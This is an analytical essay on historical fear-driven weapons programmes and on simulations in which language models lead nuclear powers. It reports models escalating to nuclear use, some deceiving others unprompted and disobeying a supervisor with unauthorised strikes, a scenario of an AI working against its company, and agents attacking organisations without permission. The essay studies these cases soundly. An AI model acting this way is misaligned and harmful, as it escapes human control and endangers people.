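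Fearon's chapter also casts doubt on the forecasts she hopes for. He argues that even a superintelligence could not reliably predict whether the United States and China will go to war in a given year, because too much depends on information nobody has. It could offer probabilities, but wars between nuclear powers are so rare that leaders would have almost no record to check them against. If two governments got different forecasts from their own secret systems, they would have no obvious way to decide which to believe.

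## Earlier weapons projects started out of fear

Governments have built weapons because they feared a rival, and have often hidden the work, though none is known to have built a superintelligence in secret. Historians can now check whether the rival was as dangerous as the builders thought, and whether the builders stopped when the danger passed. Four projects are especially useful for this: the Manhattan Project, the Soviet biological weapons programme, missile defence, and Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering a nuclear strike after an attack had killed the country's leaders. These projects can show how fear led to an arms race in particular cases, and sometimes why it didn't, but not how often it does, because they are famous partly for being so dangerous.

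### The German bomb that didn't exist

Fear of a German atomic bomb started the Manhattan Project. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. His warning also helped him argue for a faster American programme. At about the same time, German officials were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to build one.

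By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was making no real progress toward an atomic bomb. The British could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in early 1944 that he couldn't treat this conclusion as final while some reports still contradicted it.

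Groves's caution was defensible. Suppose he had initially put the chance that Germany had a crash programme at 50%, and that British spies would have missed such a programme 20% of the time. After the spies found nothing, his estimate should have fallen to about 17%, which is still high when the danger is a nuclear-armed Hitler.

In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that searched captured German laboratories, found evidence that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him later calling this evidence "irrefutable" and noting that it came eight months before the first American test. Wellerstein finds that Goudsmit was less certain at the time, and that Groves was not convinced until Allied forces had seized the German scientists and materials in the spring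 of 1945.

Other leaders had begun to describe the race differently before then. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling them that it *had been* in a race. One reader of Wellerstein's post suggested, and Wellerstein agreed, that the German threat looked smaller as the project grew because the Americans could see how much industry a bomb required. Compton had used what the Americans knew to imagine Germany succeeding quickly, but two years later the same method led to the opposite conclusion.

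### Why almost everyone stayed

Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that the physicist Joseph Rotblat's fear of Germany had helped to start the British project, and that he was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving Manhatten Project*, Rotblat explained that he had wanted the bomb only to deter a German one and had never imagined using it.

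In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote in 1985, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing four decades later and did not claim to remember the exact words, so the story is weak evidence about official policy. But it suggests that at least one senior figure had the Soviets in mind while Germany was still the stated reason for the work.

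Rotblat also asked why colleagues with the same original motive did not leave. Most often, they told him they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Secrecy made his departure less likely to change anyone's mind. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos told him not to discuss his reasons, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

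The United States began its atomic bomb project as a defence against Germany, but it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. Japan had no atomic bomb to deter. Fear of Germany explains why the weapon existed by then, but Truman had other reasons for using it, above all the hope of ending the war quickly.

### Spies and the Baruch Plan

The project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, which became America's main rival. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. Meanwhile, security officers at Los Alamos had compiled a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He easily disproved it, because the agents had recorded dates for conversations that never took place.

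Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first, a close copy of the Nagasaki design, in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two.

The main attempt to prevent this race came in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the controls.

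Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council. The two governments faced a commitment problem much like the one Goldstein describes between humans and AI, because neither could make a believable promise about what it would do once it had the advantage.

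Even a better plan might have failed, since Stalin badly wanted a bomb of his own, but the timing did not help. Baruch made his offer after the United States had a working weapon, and Aschenbrenner wants Washington to make its offer to China at roughly the same stage. At that point, the stronger side is asking the weaker one to stop before it can catch up.

### The preventive war that the United States rejected

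For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some people wanted it to use them before the Soviet Union had any. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy a potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before the enemy became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy.

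President Truman's government never adopted a policy of preventive war. It had few atomic bombs to fight one with, only nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a board of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied the planned air offensive against 70 Soviet cities. The board estimated that the offensive would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe.

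American officials also thought they had more time. Weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. This mistaken forecast may have helped keep the peace, because it gave officials less reason to hurry.

Moral objections mattered too. NSC 68, a government strategy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. When the commandant of the Air War College publicly favoured preventive war later that year, the Air Force suspended him. Truman told radio listeners in September, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war."

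This is strong evidence that fear and a monopoly on a new weapon do not have to lead to an attack. However, Truman's lead was never decisive. An AI that seemed able to disarm a rival without killing anyone would remove the Harmon board's objection and much of the moral objection. The American monopoly was also public, so officials, allies and voters could argue about how to use it, which they could not do with a secret AI.

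### A secret programme that its rivals did not match

The Soviet biological weapons programme had a less obvious connection with fear. In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme, and the country then destroyed its stocks. In a statement to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) recounts that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971. A few months later, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and possession of such weapons. The original British draft provided for on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed them.

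A common explanation for the expansion is that Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating, and the United States had given them some reason to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on the claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of the year.

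Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered, and Leitenberg's own work supports both views. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the history of the programme he published that year with Raymond Zilinskas suggests that the deception may have encouraged Soviet experiments, and that officials appear to have produced more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. But in 2014 Leitenberg told Congress, based on interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The Central Committee documents available to him never mention the deception, but they begin only in 1986 and so provide little evidence about a decision made in 1971.

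Both judgements can be right, because a false belief could have increased production of one weapon without having caused the programme. The Soviet Union began its biological weapons work in 1928, when no other country had such a programme, so fear of American cheating is at best part of the explanation.

The Soviet Union hid the programme very successfully. About 40 to 50 facilities took part, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce weapons, and together they could have made thousands of tons within a year of an order. The United States did not restart its own offensive programme, so there was no arms race. But because the weapons were secret, they could not deter anyone, and Soviet commanders had no means of delivering them to the American mainland.

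The end of the Cold War removed most of the original justification for the Soviet biological weapons programme but did not end its secrecy. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports from Kremlin documents that Soviet officials decided to keep hiding the programme after the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as 15 times. Leitenberg finds that Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. His military officials were also habitually lying to him.

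In September 1992, Russia admitted that it had violated the convention until that March and agreed to let inspectors in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992). Boris Yeltsin had promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who ran it, but the officers stayed. Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on access until they collapsed in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. The case suggests that a president may not be able to shut down a secret AI project just by ordering it, because the people who know enough to carry out the order may want the project to continue.

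### When a shield looks like preparation for an attack

Missile defence is a clear example of the security dilemma. Although an interceptor can destroy only an incoming missile, a shield protects its owner much better if the owner attacks first. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 warheads and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If the other side attacks first, 900 warheads get through. If the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, the shield can stop the 100 that are left.

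American officials made a version of this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. He answered that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later both governments accepted the argument in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide defences. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. Doubts about the technology and its cost made the limits easier to accept. Leonid Brezhnev relied heavily on the scientist Mstislav Keldysh, who opposed large investments in missile defence, as Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

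The treaty also limited things that satellites could see. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar that the Soviet Union had built near Krasnoyarsk in violation of the treaty, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later. The biological weapons convention, by contrast, covered work that Soviet scientists could hide in ordinary-looking laboratories, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

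In March 1983 President Reagan proposed defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", a plan that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He conceded in the same speech that a country with both a shield and offensive weapons could appear aggressive. Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, saw the plan that way. In an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), he said that SDI would greatly destabilise relations and that whichever side became invulnerable would "press this advantage". He also thought the Soviet Union could find cheap ways to defeat the shield.

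Reagan tried to reassure Moscow by offering to share the technology from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned missile shield. At their summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. Their talks broke down over limits on testing SDI, although nobody had built a working shield. The expectation of a future advantage was enough to block an agreement on existing weapons.

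It is less clear that American actions drove Soviet arms production. Hines (1995) interviewed many former officials for *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* and concluded that American actions had relatively little effect on the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. He attributes much of that growth to the Soviet defence industry, which Burr and Savranskaya say delivered more weapons than the armed services had requested. When some officials called for fewer missiles, industrial leaders objected that workers would lose their jobs. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the research, was not fully convinced. But if Hines is even partly right, reassuring Moscow would have reduced its fear more than its missile production.

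Almost all of the Soviet officials in the Pentagon study believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike. Some inferred this from satellite photographs showing that American missile silos had little protection and stood close together. They reasoned that a country expecting to be attacked would have protected its missiles better.

### Perimeter and the human role

According to Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, Soviet leaders from Brezhnev onwards feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. If that happened, the surviving Soviet missiles might never receive an order to launch. The fear was exaggerated but had some basis, because American war plans had long included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that the Soviet Union was about to attack.

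Former officials gave different accounts of how close war had seemed in the early 1980s. Akhromeev told Hines that the General Staff had not thought war was imminent. One of his subordinates, Gelii Batenin, could recall no tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis. An official of the Communist Party's Central Committee said that his department had regarded those years as a "pre-wartime period" and had organised night shifts.

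Perimeter was meant to ensure that a launch order would still get through. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a sequence with several human decisions. In peacetime, the system that transmitted launch orders was physically unable to send one. During a suspected attack, the political and military leaders could send a preliminary command that switched it on. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. If they died first, a reserve command post could give the order once it had confirmed the explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. Special missiles would then fly over the country and transmit the order directly to the silos.

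Witnesses disagree about whether anyone at the reserve post had to make a decision. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines and colleagues in 1992 that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure could trigger the launch without anyone pushing a button. He said the system was switched off and would operate only in a crisis. The following year Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told them that Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that nobody ever built it. A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviet Union had stopped developing automatic systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

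Soviet documents support the accounts of Surikov and Danilevich. Podvig finds that officials in the 1980s discussed activating an automatic mode in a crisis and telling the adversary, but that the idea had too little support among the leadership and the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command would therefore have had to assess the situation and decide, though it is still unknown how much freedom that person had.

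### Did Perimeter make a first strike less likely?

Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, and a source named Zheleznyakov told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying that Perimeter would "cool down all these hotheads" because they would know that revenge was certain even if they waited.

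The logic is sound. Suppose a leader receives a warning of an attack, and *p* is the chance that the warning is correct. If he waits and it is correct, he can still retaliate with probability *r*. Suppose also that he considers starting a war by mistake exactly as bad as losing the ability to retaliate. He will then launch at once only if

*p*(1 − *r*) > 1 − *p*

If the leader has a 20% chance of retaliating later, he launches when he thinks the warning is more than 56% likely to be correct. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90%, he waits unless he is more than 91% sure the warning is correct. A false alarm would then have to be much more convincing to start a war.

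The size of the benefit depends on whether Soviet leaders trusted their forces to survive an attack. Podvig thinks they did. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile missile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. He concludes that fear of losing their weapons did not pressure the leaders to launch early. But Surikov recalled that well-informed leaders doubted their missiles and communications could survive a first strike, and therefore preferred to strike first in a crisis. If he was right, Perimeter could not have reassured them much, since it could only send orders to surviving missiles.

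Perimeter also brought the risk of a false alarm, which researchers at RAND list among three ways that a nuclear war could start inadvertently. Their scenario assumes that Perimeter can launch missiles without orders from the leadership, so a war starting this way would be much less likely under the human control that Podvig describes.

Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders, but because it was secret, it could not discourage the Americans from trying to kill them. Thompson told KPBS (2009) that the United States had informed Moscow about its own airborne command posts to deter an attack. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret partly because it feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system.

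### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these weapons had aims of its own. Even a fully automatic Perimeter would only have followed the rule its designers gave it. It could not have exaggerated a threat to get permission to launch, or copied itself to avoid being switched off. The history therefore offers almost no evidence about unauthorised action by an AI.

The human role in an AI system could also be weaker than it looks. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, checked for visual confirmation and correctly reported a false alarm. An officer who got both the warning and the means of checking it from the same AI would have no independent check. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) similarly argues that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough, because people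 already base nuclear decisions on information that computers have processed. On this view, AI may worsen an existing problem rather than create a new kind.

Governments could also count bombers, missile silos and interceptors, which made it possible to agree on limits. AI capabilities are much harder to count, and a secret project in a commercial data centre could hide behind ordinary civilian work, as Biopreparat did.

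Theft would be far more serious with AI. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A government that stole a trained AI model could use it as soon as it had enough chips to run it.

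## Simulated crises with human players and with language models

Researchers can simulate an AI race or a nuclear crisis by having people or language models play the leaders. They can run the same crisis many times, which historians cannot do. But the researchers also write the rules, and some results depend more on the rules than on the players.

### People playing an AI race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising held over four years. In this role-playing game about the future of AI, two teams play states and two play companies. A facilitator decides the results of their actions with the help of dice.

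In the games, teams repeatedly raced each other, governments nationalised companies, and teams broke their agreements. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors mostly use words rather than numbers to describe how often this happened, so the share of games in which a state took over a company, for example, can't be calculated. They conclude that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

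The players' choices are better evidence than the games' endings. If a facilitator gave every rushed AI system a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and teams rushed in all 43 games, about 13 games would end in catastrophe. That number would reflect the facilitator's estimate, whatever the real danger is. But the teams themselves chose to break agreements, so the broken agreements show something about how people behave when they fear being overtaken.

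The players knew they would lose nothing if their country fell. They had also come to play a game about the dangers of AI, which may have made some of them more careful and others more dramatic than they would be in office. Everyone knew from the start that rival teams existed, so the game is more informative about open races than about a government that suddenly discovers a hidden project.

### The choice in *AI 2027*

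*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is a written scenario based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, an American company uses an AI system to do most of its research. Its safety team finds evidence that the system is working against the company, while a Chinese project is only months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system or to slow down and investigate.

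The story has two endings, depending on this decision. In one, the committee keeps racing, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts the suspect system, brings in outside experts and builds a safer successor. Humans keep control, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors present the story as their best guess at how events might unfold, though they are very uncertain about the dates. They wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They recommend neither course, and they concede that the hopeful ending is based on optimistic assumptions about how easily AI can be aligned.

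The scenario shows that a few knowledgeable people can describe a path from fear of a rival to a loss of control without including a step they find absurd. It can't show how often a real committee would vote to continue, because the authors chose the outcome of the vote and wrote a version for each result.

### Language models as heads of state

Language models can play far more games than people can. The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented countries in simulations that included invasions and cyberattacks. All five escalated. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Some of the models' written reasons cited deterrence or the advantage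 of striking first.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 newer models. Some deceived others without being told to, and some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not make the models safer. These strikes were unauthorised, at least inside the simulation, whereas the models in Rivera's experiment had the authority to choose one.

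A high rate of escalation by language models means little unless we know what people would have done with the same instructions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the two in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' answers. The difference from the experts is some evidence that the scenarios alone don't explain the models' aggression, although the game had no nuclear options.

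### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer contests between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

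Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them. Before choosing, each model had to assess the situation and predict its opponent's next move.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Nuclear use usually meant strikes on military targets. All-out nuclear war happened only three times:

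| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |
| Average escalation without a deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average escalation with a deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |

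The last two rows use Payne's numerical scale, which the models did not see. A full-scale conventional assault is 80 on this scale, the first use of a nuclear weapon is 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one to represent mistakes and technical failures, and this turned a final warning and a set of limited strikes by GPT-5.2 into attacks on cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one of its 14 appearances. With so few games, its true rate in such crises could be from 0.2% to 34%, even if each appearance is treated as independent.

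### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the one with more territory won. All but one of these 12 games ended in an outright victory. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in games with one.

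This matters for a defensive AI because a government that expects to be overtaken also has a deadline. A system that behaved cautiously in years of exercises might act very differently once it calculated that its country had three months left before it was overtaken. For this reason, Payne recommends testing models under several kinds of time pressure.

But the effect appeared mainly in GPT-5.2. Claude's average escalation rose by only 11 points under a deadline, and Gemini's fell by three. The stories also differed, with the games without deadlines concerning alliances and the rise of a new power, while those with deadlines included a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 may have reacted to the danger in the stories as well as to the shortage of time. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two. He could do so by running each story both with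 and without a deadline.

### How the models explained their choices

In one game, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win a supply of rare minerals. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and had no later chance to catch up. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

In another scenario, the players were told that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing". Against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions. It wrote that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. Three turns later, it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive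 preparations for a first strike, which is almost exactly Jervis's security dilemma.

Recognising a security dilemma did not stop Claude from escalating. It was cautious at first in that game, but gradually escalated and won. In a different scenario, it described a dangerous spiral in similar terms, then ordered several nuclear strikes because it thought backing down would invite pressure from rivals around the world.

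The models' written reasons may also not have produced their choices. Payne had the models write their assessments first and gave these back to them before they decided, which makes a connection more likely. But in games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described accurately how its opponent was exploiting its restraint and then held back again, using less force than a reader would have predicted from its analysis alone.

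Opponents reduced their escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and signals. If AI advisers on both sides of a real crisis behaved like this, a strike meant to frighten a rival into stopping would more often bring a stronger response.

### How the rules rewarded force

The scoring helps explain these results. Whichever side chose the more forceful action in a turn generally gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two actions. A side that gained enough territory won immediately. Nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a side that chose it alone could win.

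Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to yield. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, conceding usually meant losing territory, and the only possible benefit was a milder response from an opponent that had its own reasons to keep pushing. The models couldn't see the numbers, but they saw the results of every earlier turn.

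Payne also concludes that opponents exploit restraint, citing GPT-5.2's defeats in games without deadlines. That is true in his game, where restraint loses territory by design. In a real dispute over AI projects, a government that held back might gain time for inspections, keep its allies or avoid a war that would ruin both sides. A simulation that gives no value to these outcomes will overstate the case for force.

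Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. The scenario about an expected attack told players that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Another said that all options had to be considered if the alternative was national annihilation. Claude once justified threatening the enemy's cities by citing its assigned role as the aggressor and an instruction that the opportunity might not return. A model that strikes after reading such instructions may be following them.

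### Many single decisions instead of a few long games

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, avoid several of these problems. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies AI training data. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses. The options appeared in random order, and no choice earned points.

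In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

This looks very different from nuclear use in 20 games out of 21, but a game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

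1 − 0.981^32 ≈ 46%

Repetition could therefore explain much of the difference. The rest probably comes from the scoring, the prompts and the way each side's escalation provoked the other. An AI that advised a government every day for years would also make many decisions, so a small chance of recommending a strike each time could matter a great deal.

To test whether fear changes the models' answers, Jensen and colleagues also compared each escalation scenario with versions that added two sentences, one stating that the country's survival was in danger and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models made nuclear choices more often when the sentences were added. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the stated danger from the effect of suggesting a strike.

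All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a government that asked the same question twice might get different recommendations. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. They may have been imitating descriptions of North Korea in their training data, in which case their choices would reveal less about any aims of their own.

### How easily wording changes the result

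In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played out a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. A prompt that emphasised coercion made all eight escalate more, and one that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. Escalation in this game included economic pressure and harsh public statements as well as military moves, so the results are weak evidence about nuclear war. They do suggest that a government could make its AI adviser more or less aggressive by changing the instructions, perhaps without realising it.

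The language of the prompt can also affect a model's recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Every model was given the same history up to the tenth and last round and then had to choose. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Since only the language had changed, it must have caused the difference.

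In the same study, several of the nine models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part when they presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Models may therefore be more willing to attack in a game than in reality, which is a problem for all these experiments. This possibility offers only limited reassurance about real use, because an official who wanted a plan could also call the request an exercise.

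Developers replace models quickly, so these percentages are not reliable forecasts for whatever system a government might build next. But researchers found the sensitivity to wording in the models of 2024 and again in those of 2026. That sensitivity is a reason to distrust any single test, including one in which a model behaves peacefully.

### Was any model told only to defend?

None of these studies isolates the effect of a defensive instruction on first strikes. To do that, researchers would have to compare a model told only to protect its country with the same model given a different instruction in the same crisis.

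In Payne's games, the defender was always the country with the larger army, fewer nuclear weapons and a leader described as unpredictable and fond of risk. It could also win by taking territory, so its role was not purely defensive. The aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. That result can't show whether the label "defender" made a model more or less likely to strike first, because the label always came with those other traits.

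The scenario about an expected nuclear attack comes closer, since the players were trying to survive. But they were also told that striking first would work, so a model that attacked might have been reacting to the fear, the advice or the deadline.

### An experiment that could answer the question

The language study provides a good pattern. Researchers could write a crisis in which a country's AI system discovers that a rival has hidden a powerful AI project, and then change only the model's instructions between runs. They would tell the model in some runs to advance the country's interests, in others to protect the country from attack, and in the rest to protect it without ever attacking first.

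The researchers would also vary the evidence about the rival, so that it suggested the project was harmless in some runs, suggested it was hostile in others, and was unclear in the rest. The model could repair its own country's networks, demand an inspection, warn allies, secretly sabotage the project or attack it openly. The prompt would not mention first strikes or recommend any option, and peaceful choices would have to be able to succeed.

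The comparison would then separate the effect of an apparent threat from the effect of the instruction. Suppose that with harmless evidence the model attacked in 2% of runs under either of the first two instructions. If hostile evidence raised this to 10% under both, the apparent threat from the rival would explain the increase. If the rate rose to 10% when the model was told to advance the country's interests but to 20% when it was told to protect the country, the defensive instruction would have made the model more likely to attack when the evidence was hostile. The third instruction would show whether a simple ban removed the effect.

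A further version could vary how long the model must protect the country. The first-strike calculation predicts more attacks over fifty years than over one. If the length made no difference, that would be evidence against this explanation of how defence turns into attack.

The experiment would need many more runs than a tournament of 21 games. Researchers would need about 435 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10% at the usual standard of statistical significance. Three instructions and three kinds of evidence make nine groups, or about 3,900 runs for each model. This is feasible, since Jensen and colleagues collected more than 47,000 answers from each model they tested. But repeated answers to one scenario tend to resemble each other, and the researchers would have to write many different crises to be sure that the result did not depend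 on one of them.

So far the model has only given advice. To study unauthorised action, the researchers could let it control a simulated network, tell it that only a human may approve an attack, and record whether it attacks anyway. The network would have to be realistic enough that the model did not treat the task as a game. Existing tests of AI behaviour also face this difficulty.

Studying unilateral use requires human subjects. Researchers could give serving or former officials the same crises, along with an AI system's recommendation to attack, and record who approves it. They would tell some officials, chosen at random, that the project was secret and the others that their legislature knew about it, to test whether secrecy itself makes officials more likely to approve an attack. Officials are hard to recruit, and with 50 in each group the experiment could reliably detect only a large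 effect, such as an increase in approvals from 10% to about a third.

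## What AI systems, companies and governments did up to late 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI built AI systems so good at breaking into computers that the companies restricted access and let defenders use them first. This is the nearest public parallel to a secretly built defensive AI. That year, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, also attacked real organisations without permission, and the United States and China agreed to a new official dialogue about AI. Unlike simulated crises, these events involved real networks and governments, but there are few of them, and much of the evidence comes from the companies.

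### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

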